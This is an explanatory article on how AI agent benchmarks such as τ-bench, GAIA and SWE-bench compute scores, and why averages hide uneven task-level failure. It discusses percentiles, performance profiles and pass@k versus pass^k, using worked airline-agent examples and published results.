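# Evaluating generalist AI agents: what average benchmark scores hide, and what held-out, long and shifted tests add

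## What a benchmark score for an AI agent measures

An AI agent is an AI model together with software that lets it act through tools over many steps. In an example from *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a language model on its own can explain how to book a flight, while an agent can go to the airline's website, fill in the forms and complete the purchase. Developers offer generalist agents for almost any task of this kind, from fixing software to answering customers, which makes them hard to test because nobody can try them on everything.

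Researchers rely on benchmarks to evaluate AI agents. A benchmark is a finite list of tasks, each with a rule for deciding whether the agent succeeded. The result is usually a single number, the average success over the list. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes this average as the dominant way of evaluating agents. Producing it takes a complex testing setup, even though it looks as simple as an exam mark.

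### From one task to a score

τ-bench (after the Greek letter tau) is a test of customer-service agents that the company Sierra launched in June 2024. It puts the agent in the place of an employee at an airline or a shop. One of the airline tasks, number 27 in the second edition, turns on whether a customer with a complaint should receive a compensation certificate. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, examined what happened when three models attempted it.

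The agent starts with a written policy, like one an airline would give new staff, and about a dozen tools for looking up customers and reservations, searching for flights, changing or cancelling bookings, and issuing certificates. A second language model plays the customer, following a script that the agent cannot see, so the agent has to learn the request through conversation.

At each step the agent's model receives the conversation so far and writes either a message to the customer or a call to a tool. The software around the model, known as the scaffold or harness, turns that text into an action, runs the tool on a simulated database and feeds the result back. In task 27 the agent has to check the complaint against the airline's records and then apply a compensation clause that allows a certificate "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling". The agents consistently read the change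 or cancellation as a precondition and withheld the certificate.

The run ends when the conversation ends. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to graded result, and the grader, which can be a program, a model or a person, decides whether it succeeded. τ-bench mainly uses a program, which compares the final state of the database with the state that the annotator's list of correct actions would produce. What the agent says in the chat does not affect this comparison. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of a flight booking, where the agent may say it has booked the flight but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In task 27, the annotator had read the compensation clause leniently, so the expected database contained a certificate that the agents' databases lacked. Cao counted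 four runs each by GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3, and all twelve failed.

Averaging comes last. If pᵢ is the share of successful runs on task i, and the list has n tasks, then

success rate = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.

People also write this quantity as pass@1. In Cao's study, each model attempted 50 airline tasks four times each and so received 200 verdicts. GPT-5 succeeded in 120 runs, a score of 60%. Each task is worth two percentage points, and every model scored zero on task 27. If the annotator had preferred the stricter reading of the clause, the same behaviour would have passed, and each model could have scored up to two points more.

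Task 27 is not an isolated case. Cao found seven airline tasks out of 50 in which the policy supported more than one defensible course of action but the grader accepted only one. The *Benchmark* page of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that runs agents on many test sets, lists 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original edition as having known problems in their grading or specification. Sierra has since repaired many of them, and Cao counts 29 airline tasks that changed in the third edition. A grader can also fail an agent that does better than the task's author foresaw. In a flight-booking task that Anthropic describes, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy that led to a better result for the customer, and the grader marked this as a failure. A success rate is therefore the share of runs that ended in an outcome the grader accepts. On a well-made task,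 this is also the share of runs in which the agent did the job.

### What else goes into the number

An agent benchmark tests a model and its scaffold working together, which is how Anthropic's guide defines the evaluation of an agent, though leaderboards and announcements tend to attach the score to the model. The scaffold determines which tools the model has, what it can see of its earlier work and how its text is turned into actions. Changing the scaffold can change which model scores higher.

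An agent's score also depends on its reasoning setting. Many current models can reason at length before they act, and users can choose how much they do so. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on GAIA, a test of general assistants. Using the same scaffold, the model answered 64.2% of the questions correctly at high reasoning effort and 56.4% without it. Surprisingly, the higher-scoring run was also slightly cheaper, at about $122 against $131. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the March 2026 announcement of the benchmark's third edition, reports a wider gap in customer service, with roughly 85% for text agents with reasoning and 54% for text models without it. This comparison is less controlled because it covers different kinds of model instead of one model at two settings.

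An agent's score can depend as much on the information within its reach as on its reasoning. The third edition of τ-bench includes a banking domain in which the agent must find the relevant rules among 698 documents. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, the best model at the release, completed about 25% of those tasks. When Sierra gave it exactly the documents each task required, it completed 40%. The difference of about 15 percentage points comes from having to search for the documents. The model still failed 60% of the tasks when it had the right documents, so those failures have some other cause.

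Benchmarks also limit how long each run can last, some by capping the number of turns or tool calls and others by setting a time limit. In *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), the maintainers of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on technical command-line tasks, treat resource limits as part of a task's difficulty and keep them close to what the task's author intended. They also report how many of each harness's failed runs were timeouts. This is useful because an agent that ran out of time gets the same zero as one that didn't know how to proceed.

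A benchmark score depends partly on chance because an agent can behave differently each time it attempts a task. On GAIA, the environment varies too. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) notes that agents there retrieve live web results and chain several steps together, so they can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Running each task more times does not change the expected average, but it shows how much the average varies by chance. Many evaluators still run each task only once to save money. *Prefix Executability* (2026), a study of 164 airline and retail tasks, did so for every combination of method and model, and acknowledges that this cannot reveal variation between runs.

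El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, draw the general conclusion that prompt format, settings and execution context are part of what is being measured. They seem to be right. Two published scores on the same benchmark are therefore comparable only if their set-ups were comparable, and readers can't tell that from the percentages alone.

### τ-bench, GAIA and SWE-bench

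Three test sets come up again and again in research on agents.

τ-bench began with airline and retail customers. In 2024 GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded in about 61% of retail runs and 35% of airline runs. The second edition, τ²-bench, which Sierra released in June 2025, made the customer a participant whom the agent must guide through part of the work. τ³-bench added the banking documents, and spoken conversations over noisy phone lines. On the older airline, retail and telecom tasks, frontier models now routinely pass 80%, according to Sierra.

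*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) tests general assistants on 466 questions written by people. The questions were designed to be simple in concept but tedious to answer. For one of them, the assistant must find the enrolment figure that a US government website lists for a particular clinical trial on acne patients. Questions at the easiest of the three levels take a person at most about five steps, while those at the hardest can take any number of steps and tools. Each question has a single short answer, so a program can grade it by near-exact matching. The team withheld the answers to 300 questions to run a public leaderboard. At the time, people scored 92% and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%.

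*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests programming with 2,294 real problems that users had reported in 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. The agent receives the report and the project's code, and must edit the code to fix the problem. The grader then runs the project's tests, including at least one that failed before the original human fix and passed after it, and typically about fifty more that check whether the edit broke anything else. The best model in 2023 solved 1.96% of the problems. Some tasks were unfair, with vague descriptions or tests so specific that they rejected other valid solutions, according to *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024). OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench team on a cleaned version, SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic reports that scores on this version rose from 40% to over 80% in a single year. In February 2026,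 OpenAI declared that it was no longer useful, partly because models had been trained on some of the problems.

### Three claims that one score may carry

Suppose an agent scores 60% on the airline tasks. At a minimum, this means the agent completed 60% of those 50 tasks in that set-up, which leaves little to dispute apart from grading errors and luck between runs. An airline thinking of using the agent wants to know whether it would do about as well on similar tasks from its own customers. People who write about progress towards general AI often want the score to support a much larger claim, that the agent is broadly competent.

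Statistical methods can estimate how well a model would perform on tasks similar to those in a benchmark. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the US standards institute's February 2026 guide to evaluation statistics, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on a fixed list of questions, from generalized accuracy, or performance across the wider population of similar questions. To estimate generalized accuracy, an evaluator treats the list as a sample from that population, which increases the margin of error. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the list even when the evidence doesn't show whether they differ across the population.

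A benchmark score is evidence about how an agent would do on tasks like those in the benchmark, so it matters how those tasks were chosen. For SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues started from about 90,000 proposed code changes and kept roughly one in 40. They kept a change only if the project had accepted it, it resolved a reported problem, it touched the tests, and it made at least one test go from failing to passing. Grading requires tests, but these filters also favour well-kept projects and problems that a test can capture. GAIA's questions are all in English and have short factual answers. They never require the agent to upload a file, post a comment or book a meeting, because GAIA's makers did not want test runs to spam real websites. A good GAIA score is therefore decent evidence that an agent can look things up and work things out, but almost no evidence that it can do tasks such as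 booking meetings.

A high score on GAIA does not establish that a system is broadly competent, though people usually want to read it that way. Mialon and colleagues wrote that a system able to solve GAIA "would arguably be a competent General AI" under one published scheme of levels. The questions require web search, images, files and arithmetic in many combinations, and almost anyone can answer them given a little time, so an assistant that cannot do so hardly deserves to be called general. This is a reason to expect a generally competent system to pass, but it does not show that every system that passes is generally competent.

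Adding more tasks to a benchmark would help less than one might hope, because the range of tasks people could give a generalist agent is open-ended. There is no complete list of these tasks, and nobody has settled how much each kind should count, so nobody has drawn a random sample of them or could say what one would look like. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers disagree even about what "generalizable" covers. One group applies it to an agent that picks up and places objects in various indoor settings, another to one that also works outdoors, and another to one that handles travel and shopping websites. They propose building a shared tree of domains and tasks on top of official industry classifications, so that anyone claiming generality has to specify the branch. This would make claims easier to compare, but someone would still have to choose the tasks on each branch and the weight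 of each branch in the total.

*OmniaBench* (2026), the most determined attempt at breadth so far, has the same limit. Teams at Huawei Cloud and Peking University identified 354 narrow domains from app stores, product documents and industry sources, and generated 1,431 tasks in simulated environments. The best model they tested, Claude Sonnet 5, scored 58.5%. The benchmark covers far more than 50 airline conversations and is surely better at finding weak spots. But its score, like 80% on τ-bench, is not the share of all possible tasks that the model can do. The same model would have scored differently on another mix of domains, or on harder tasks within them. El Filali and Bedar call attempts to measure abstract abilities such as reasoning the most methodologically fragile use of evaluation, and broad competence is more abstract than most such abilities.

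No sample of tasks can settle how well an agent would do on other tasks, so researchers test the inferences people draw from benchmark scores where they seem most likely to fail. A held-out test uses tasks that its makers kept from the developers and out of the training data, to check whether an agent that did the benchmark tasks would do similar ones. Long and shifted tests each check part of the broader inference that the agent is generally competent. A long test uses tasks that would take a skilled person hours or days, to check whether success on short tasks carries over to long ones. A shifted test changes the conditions around a task, or adds someone who is trying to make the agent fail, to check whether success in a benchmark's tidy setting carries over to the settings where people would use the agent.

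## How averaging hides failure on particular tasks

Agents can fail in very different ways and still have the same success rate. Suppose a benchmark has 100 customer requests to an airline: 20 refunds, 40 booking changes and 40 other requests. Three agents attempt it many times, and each averages 80%.

A benchmark of 100 tasks might contain 20 refunds, 40 booking changes and 40 other requests. Agent A succeeds 80% of the time on every task. Agent B never completes a refund but always succeeds on the other 80 tasks. Agent C completes booking changes only half the time but always succeeds on the other 60 tasks. All three average 80%, because 100 × 0.8, 80 + 20 × 0 and 60 + 40 × 0.5 all equal 80.

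The 80% average is every customer's chance of success with agent A, but no customer of agent B or C has that chance. Agent A fails one request in five, whatever the request. If the customer can see the failure and it has done no harm, they can try again, and the chance of at least one success rises to 96% with two independent attempts and over 99% with three. Agent B never completes a refund, however often the customer tries, but it handles every other request correctly. Agent C completes a booking change half the time, so two independent attempts give a 75% chance of success.

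A steady score doesn't rule out agent B's kind of failure. If evaluators repeat the whole benchmark, B scores exactly 80% every time, while A's score varies by a few points. B would even score higher than A on pass^k, the probability that all k runs at a task succeed, because its result on each task never varies.

Evaluators can tell the agents apart by sorting the results by kind of request, which works even with one run per task. All 20 of B's failures would be refunds, whereas A would fail about four refunds and the rest of its failures would be spread over the other requests. But this only works if somebody thought of refunds as a separate kind. Evaluators can also run each task several times. If they run each task six times, B fails every refund all six times. A has a chance of 0.2⁶, or about 1 in 16,000, of failing any given task all six times, and C has a 1 in 64 chance of doing so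 on a booking change. Repeated runs would therefore reveal B's consistent failures on refunds even if nobody had suspected them.

### How weights change a ranking

A plain average is a weighted average in which every task has the same weight. The general form is

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where pᵢ is the success rate on task i and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Under equal weights, a kind of task counts for as much as its share of the list, and that share may reflect little more than which tasks were easy to collect. The three airline agents tie at 80% only because the list contains 20 refunds and 40 booking changes. Other mixes give other results:

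| Refunds / changes / other requests | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 40% / 40% (the benchmark) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| One third each | 80% | 67% | 83% |
| 50% / 20% / 30% | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| 5% / 60% / 35% | 80% | 95% | 70% |

Agent A scores the same in every row because it does equally well on every task, while B and C swap places. An airline that handles mostly refunds should rank C first and B last, and one that handles few refunds and many booking changes should rank B first and C last. Both rankings are correct, even though the agents themselves are the same.

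Real benchmarks involve the same choice of how to weight tasks. *OmniaBench* groups its 354 narrow domains into 90 broad ones, divided between consumer, business and employee settings. Employee settings account for 30 of the broad domains but only 67 of the narrow ones, so they would make up a third of the score if every broad domain counted equally, and 19% if every narrow domain did. Neither figure seems more correct than the other. The weighting could well matter at the top of the table, where GPT-5.6 Sol finished only 1.4 points behind Claude Sonnet 5. *OmniaBench* reports clear differences between domains, and if the two models are strong in different domains, a small change in the weights could close that gap.

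The mix of tasks can also change over time. In January 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, enlarged its main set from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. The number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, or from 8% of the set to 14%. An unchanged agent that could do every shorter task but none of these long ones would have averaged 92% on the old set and 86% on the new one. METR avoids this problem because it fits a curve of success against task length instead of reporting a plain average. Most benchmarks do report a plain average, and composite indices that combine several benchmarks add another set of weights.

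### The Atari games

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error with rewards, ran into this problem before today's language-model agents existed. Their standard test of general competence was the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 video games that Bellemare and colleagues introduced in 2013. Independent companies had made the 57 games in the usual set for human players, so the researchers couldn't design them to suit their own methods.

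Points in one game mean nothing in another, so researchers put every game on a common scale:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random).

Here "random" is the score of a player that presses buttons at random, which counts as 0%, and "human" is a reference score from a human player, which counts as 100%. Scores can go above 100%, but how far above varies widely between games. In *Skiing*, where scores are negative, random play gets about −17,098, the human reference is −4,337 and the best possible score is −3,272, so a perfect run gets only 108%. In many other games, agents scored above 1,000%.

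The mean can hide failure in most games. An agent that scores 1,000% in one game and 0% in nine others averages 100%, which looks like human-level play across all ten. On the full set of 57 games, DeepMind's agent MuZero had a mean of 5,662%. Going from random to perfect play in *Skiing* adds 108 points to the score for that game but less than two points to the mean, so anyone trying to raise the mean had almost no reason to work on *Skiing*.

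In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) set out to beat the human reference in every game, so they needed measures that would show whether they had. One was a capped score, which counts anything above 100% as 100% and anything below 0% as 0% before averaging. They also reported low percentiles, such as the 5th, which is the score one twentieth of the way along when an agent's 57 scores are ranked from worst to best. The table below includes R2D2, an earlier agent on which Agent57 builds.

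| | MuZero | R2D2 | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5,662% | 4,622% | 4,766% |
| Median | 2,382% | 1,936% | 1,933% |
| Capped mean | 89.9% | 94.3% | 100% |
| Games above the human reference | 51 | 52 | 57 |
| 10th percentile | 76% | 115% | 184% |
| 5th percentile | 0.03% | 50% | 117% |

MuZero has the best mean and median but the worst capped mean. It did no better than random play in the game *Venture*. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the team took MuZero's results from the MuZero paper but reported the best point in training for the agents it ran itself. That difference is unlikely to explain a gap between 0.03% and 117%.

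Capping stops a few enormous scores from dominating the mean, but the capped mean can still hide failure in particular games. A capped mean of 90% could come from an agent that falls slightly short in every game or from one that learns nothing in about six games. We need the low percentiles to tell these agents apart. The same is true of the three airline agents. Their results on each task cannot exceed 100%, so capping leaves all three averages at 80%.

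Improving the worst scores took much more training. Agent57 overtook the human reference in 51 games within its first 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion to overtake it in the last one, *Skiing*. R2D2 could also beat the human reference in *Skiing* if researchers set it to weight distant rewards almost as heavily as immediate ones, but that setting made it unstable across the full set of games. Agent57 avoided this problem by using a controller to choose the setting for each game. Its mean score was still well below MuZero's, so a reader who looked only at means would have thought Agent57 was a step backwards.

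### Medians, interquartile means and profiles

A single huge score can't distort the median, but the median can still hide failure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that an agent can score zero on nearly half the tasks without changing its median. The paper's main concern was the effect of chance on results from only a few runs. Training an agent on dozens of games takes a lot of computation, so most papers reported five runs or fewer. On a 26-game version of the Atari test, the researchers found that a dependable median would take something like 50 to 100 runs.

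The interquartile mean is a proposed alternative to the mean and the median. It pools the scores from all runs on all tasks, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. The result varies much less between sets of runs, and a few huge scores cannot dominate it. It also falls when an agent scores zero on nearly half the tasks, a failure that can leave the median unchanged.

Dropping the lowest quarter of results is the wrong method for finding an agent's worst tasks, though, because it can remove the failures on those tasks. Each of the three airline agents fails in 20% of its runs. Over many runs, those failures all fall in the discarded quarter, so all three agents get an interquartile mean of 100%. Trimming success rates per task in the same way is even more misleading, because it ranks agent B first with 100%, although B has never completed a refund. C gets 85% and A gets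 80%.

Agarwal and colleagues designed the interquartile mean for game scores and did not intend it to stand alone. They also recommended performance profiles, which show the whole distribution. For every threshold τ, the profile gives the share of runs that score above it:

profile(τ) = number of runs scoring above τ / total number of runs.

Plotted against a score threshold, the share of games in which an agent scores above that threshold starts high and falls as the threshold rises. An early drop in the curve shows that the agent does badly in some games. If one agent's curve lies above another's everywhere, that agent is better whichever threshold a reader cares about. With many tasks, though, the curves usually cross. For example, the Atari agent IQN was ahead of another agent, Rainbow, at thresholds of twice the human level and above, but behind it at lower thresholds. More worryingly,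 the team found that recent methods had gained on humans on average while seeming to do worse in the games where they were still below human level.

Profiles need to be adapted for today's agents. A run that can only pass or fail scores 1 or 0, so the profile of single runs is a flat line at the success rate, which is 80% for all three airline agents. A profile of success rates per task separates them. Agent A succeeds more than half the time on all 100 tasks, B on 80 and C on 60. At a threshold of 90%, A's count falls to zero, while B's and C's don't change.

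The drawback is that each task needs several runs. Agarwal and colleagues warn that profiles built from task averages are biased when runs are few, and they prefer profiles built from individual runs partly for that reason. Averaging within a task can also hide large differences between runs. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), for example, lists Agent57's score in the game *Berzerk* as 31,565 plus or minus 34,278.

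### Comparing agents at every percentile

A year after Agent57, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind defined progress by low percentiles in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). They trained agents in XLand, a simulated 3D environment that can generate a practically endless supply of games. Each task combines a landscape, a goal for each player and the behaviour of up to two other players. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or to stay out of an opponent's sight. A task lasts 900 time steps, about two minutes, and the agent earns a point for each step at which its goal is met.

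The number of points an agent can earn varies widely between tasks. A player that starts next to the sphere it must stand near can collect points from the first moment, while one that has to search for the sphere, or fight over it, cannot. An average of raw points would therefore favour agents that do well on tasks that offer many points. The researchers instead rescaled the score on each task against the level that agents had reached so far, and raised that level as new generations of agents improved. They then ranked each agent's rescaled scores from worst to best and took the values from the 0th percentile (the single worst task) to the 50th.

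One agent counts as better than another only if it is lower at none of these percentiles and higher at one or more. An agent cannot make up for a worse showing on its weakest tasks by doing brilliantly on its strongest. Here are the airline agents on the same scale, using success rates per task:

| Percentile of tasks | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0th (worst task) | 80% | 0% | 50% |
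| 10th | 80% | 0% | 50% |
| 30th | 80% | 100% | 50% |
| 50th | 80% | 100% | 100% |

None of the three agents is better than another by this rule. A does better than B at the low end of the scores but worse higher up, and the other pairs show the same kind of reversal. An agent does count as better under the rule if it improves on one task without getting worse on any other. If the developers of agent B got it to complete one refund in ten and kept its other results unchanged, the new version would rank above the old one, although its average would rise by only two points.

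The XLand team also used the percentiles to steer training. Their system kept changing the mix of practice tasks to improve the agents across the whole range, and this worked much better than drawing tasks uniformly at random. The final agent earned some reward on every test task that a human could solve, including types of games it had never practised. That is a real achievement at the 0th percentile, but the standard is modest, because an agent can earn some reward by meeting its goal for one step out of 900.

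Percentile curves don't show which tasks have the lowest scores, so an agent that never completes refunds can have the same curve as one that fails 20 requests of some other kind. A low-scoring task may also be faulty, like τ-bench's airline task 27, which has a disputed compensation clause. Someone therefore has to check the lowest-scoring tasks before attributing the failures to the agent.

### Uneven success in current agents

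The evidence suggests that real agents, unlike agent A, don't spread their failures evenly over tasks of similar difficulty. GPT-5's time horizon, the task length at which METR predicts that it succeeds half the time, is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest, rather than succeeding about half the time on each.

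Chance alone could not plausibly produce this pattern. METR normally runs each task six times. If the agent had a 50% chance of success on every task, it would succeed in all six runs on about one task in 64 and fail all six on another one in 64. Six runs are too few to establish that an agent "always" or "never" succeeds at a task, since an agent that succeeds 90% of the time still has a 53% chance of six successes in a row. Some tasks may therefore be in the wrong group, but the three groups would remain. GPT-5 looks like a mixture of agent B and agent C.

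These tasks are also fairly alike. Most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and all have clear instructions and automatic grading. METR expects time horizons to vary much more across the whole range of paid work, by several orders of magnitude.

Models newer than GPT-5 (August 2025) can do much longer tasks, but their abilities are still uneven. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November 2026 evaluations of public models, which include tasks that call for judgement. One task was to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the same update, progress on tasks with automatically checkable answers was still exponential.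 A benchmark of mostly checkable tasks would barely register the failure to design useful evaluations.

OpenAI has found similar differences among tasks that its own researchers gave to coding agents. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), success means that an agent finished a task without human intervention. Between August 1 and October 18, OpenAI estimated success at 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

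The 54-point gap doesn't come from a controlled comparison, because nobody matched the two kinds of work for length or difficulty, and researchers chose what to delegate. The success rates are also estimates. For an earlier post, from September 2026, OpenAI had an AI agent classify the outcomes and left out those the agent was unsure about. OpenAI also found that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention, so counting all successes would have greatly overstated how independently the agents worked.

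The overall average is also hard to interpret because it depends on which tasks people delegate. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, agents would succeed 36% of the time with 20% monitoring and 80% serving code, and 68% of the time with the proportions reversed. OpenAI reported that success on tasks worth two to four hours of human work rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise. Success rates for each kind of work in both months would help separate these explanations.

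### Choosing between agents

An obvious objection is that an airline has to choose one agent, and curves that cross don't show which one to choose. Any choice between agents requires some summary of their performance, even if it's only in the buyer's head, and the success rate is at least simple and familiar.

The reply is right that a summary is needed, but it doesn't follow that the summary should be an equally weighted mean. A buyer who knows what its own customers ask for can apply its own weights, provided the evaluator has published results for each kind of task. A buyer who doesn't know, or who cares about the customers with the worst service, can use a figure that depends on the weakest results. The common options treat the three airline agents very differently:

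| Summary | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Median task | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Interquartile mean of tasks | 80% | 100% | 85% |
| Weakest kind of request | 80% | 0% | 50% |
| 10th percentile of tasks | 80% | 0% | 50% |
| Mean of the worst quarter of tasks | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Tasks it never completes | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The measures in the last four rows show agent B's failure on refunds. The success rate on the weakest kind of request is probably the most useful, because it identifies the problem and can be estimated from one run per task when each kind contains a fair number of tasks. It depends on grouping requests sensibly. If the benchmark's makers had put refunds into a larger group called "payments", averaging within that group would have partly hidden agent B's failure.

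Figures for single tasks don't require this grouping, but they do require repeated runs. With one run per task, each agent fails about 20 tasks, and the 10th-percentile success rate is zero for all three. Even with six runs, bad luck makes an agent's lowest-scoring tasks look worse than they are. Agent A would probably complete at least one task no more than twice in six attempts, even though its true success rate on that task is 80%. Evaluators can correct for this by using some runs to identify the worst tasks and fresh runs to measure success on them.

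The airline can combine a floor with an average. For example, it might require at least 50% on every kind of request and choose the agent with the highest mean among those that qualify. This excludes agent B and leaves A and C tied, so the airline would choose between them based on its own mix of requests. Another airline whose staff already handle every refund by hand might still buy agent B, because it is the only one of the three that would never fail on the remaining requests, a strength that the 80% average also hides.

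## Whether an agent succeeds every time

Agent C completes a booking change about half the time, so it can do the task, but customers can't rely on it. Researchers use two measures to distinguish what an agent can do from what it does every time. Both require running each task several times.

### pass@k and pass^k

pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds. It comes from research on code generation, where a programmer can generate several solutions, test them all and keep one that works. pass^k, read as "pass hat k", is the probability that all k runs succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues at Sierra introduced it with τ-bench in 2024, because a company that serves customers needs an agent to handle the same request correctly each time.

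If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and its runs are independent, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ.

A benchmark's score is the average of these values over its tasks. When k is 1, both measures equal the ordinary success rate. As k grows, pass@k rises towards the share of tasks the agent can ever complete, and pass^k falls towards the share it never fails.

The three airline agents that average 80% come out very differently with k = 4:

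| | Success rate | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A (80% on every task) | 80% | 99.8% | 41% |
| Agent B (never completes the 20 refunds) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Agent C (50% on the 40 booking changes) | 80% | 97.5% | 62.5% |

pass^4 is the chance that an agent succeeds on all four attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. Agent A succeeds 80% of the time on each task, so its pass^4 is 0.8⁴, or 0.41. Agent B always succeeds on 80 tasks and always fails on the other 20, so it scores 0.80. Agent C always succeeds on 60 tasks and succeeds half the time on the other 40, so it scores (60 + 40 × 0.5⁴)/100, or 0.625. pass^4 ranks B first despite its failures on refunds, so pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds, should be reported with it. B scores 0.80 on both measures because retrying never helps on the tasks it fails.

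It is tempting to skip the separate tasks and raise the average success rate to the kth power. That gives 0.41 for all three agents, which is right only for A. The reason is that the curve y = xᵏ bends upwards, or in mathematical terms is convex, for any k above 1. Jensen's inequality states that for a convex function, the average of the function's values is at least as large as the function of the average:

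average of pᵢᵏ ≥ (average of pᵢ)ᵏ.

The two sides are equal only if the agent has the same chance of success on every task. Otherwise the shortcut understates pass^k, and the error grows as the tasks differ more in difficulty. With k = 2, the error is exactly the variance of the success rates across tasks. The shortcut gives 80% squared, or 64%, for A, B and C. Adding their variances of 0, 0.16 and 0.06 gives pass^2 values of 64%, 80% and 70%.

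The first τ-bench results show how large the error can be. Raising GPT-4o's 61% average on retail tasks to the eighth power gives a pass^8 of about 2%, but the actual figure was just under 25%. Sierra rightly presented the fall from 61% to 25% as a sign of inconsistency, but a model with the same 61% chance of success on every task would have fallen much further.

### Estimating the two measures

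Nobody knows an agent's true chance of success on a task. Evaluators run the task n times, count c successes, and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The formula for pass^k looks at every possible set of k runs and gives the share of sets in which all the runs succeeded. With six runs and k = 4 there are 15 such sets:

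| Successes in six runs | Estimated pass@4 | Estimated pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 67% | 0% |
| 2 | 93% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 7% |
| 5 | 100% | 33% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

If an agent fails one of six runs, the estimate of pass^4 drops from 1 to 1/3, because 10 of the 15 possible sets of four runs include the failed run. This estimate is very rough for a single task, but the errors average out over many tasks and repeated evaluations.

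A simpler method uses the observed success rate c/n in place of p. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this overstates pass^k on average, again because of convexity. A count above the expected number raises the kth power by more than an equally large shortfall lowers it. If an agent succeeds half the time, its true pass^4 is 6.25%. Over many sets of six runs, the simpler method averages 13%, while the formula above averages 6.25%.

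Even 20 failures in a row don't establish that an agent can never do a task, because an agent that succeeds a tenth of the time still has a 12% chance of failing 20 times in a row. A constant failure therefore means a task that the agent has failed in every run so far, and an intermittent failure means a task that it has failed in some runs and passed in others.

### Twenty runs of each business task

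Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 tasks from retail, travel, car insurance, a bank's internal IT support and a consulting firm's IT and HR support. The tasks and grading work much as in τ-bench. Each model attempted every task 20 times, for 10,140 runs in total. Two of the models had almost the same average:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
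| Success rate | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| Tasks passed in all 20 runs | 231 | 68 |
| Tasks passed in some runs | 129 | 408 |
| Tasks passed in no run | 147 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra is closer to agent B and Kimi K3 to agent A. On most of these tasks, GPT-6 Astra either always succeeds or always fails. Kimi K3 succeeds on some attempts and fails on others in four tasks out of five.

GPT-6 Astra failed 147 tasks every time, and faulty tasks can't explain most of those failures. Kimi K3 failed only 31 tasks every time, so it must have passed at least 116 of the 147 at least once. Some of the variation between runs comes from outside the models. The simulated user opens with the same words each time but phrases later replies differently, and the team counted technical errors as failures.

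Kimi K3 passed 68 of 507 tasks, or 13.4%, in all 20 runs, but the paper reports its pass^20 as 17.6%. Li and colleagues used the simpler method, which overstates the result. They preferred it because the other formula gives zero to any task with fewer than k successes, and so can't separate weak models on hard tasks. That is a fair reason when ranking weak models, but the counts are better evidence of whether an agent succeeds every time.

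GPT-6 Astra shows a similar pattern on *CWE-bench* (2026), a set of 250 tasks in which agents repair security flaws in software. It passed all four runs on 138 tasks and some but not all runs on 44. Claude Opus 5.5 passed all four on 132 tasks and some but not all on 66. A user who could test each repair and try again would complete more tasks with Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 198 at least once, compared with 182 for GPT-6 Astra.

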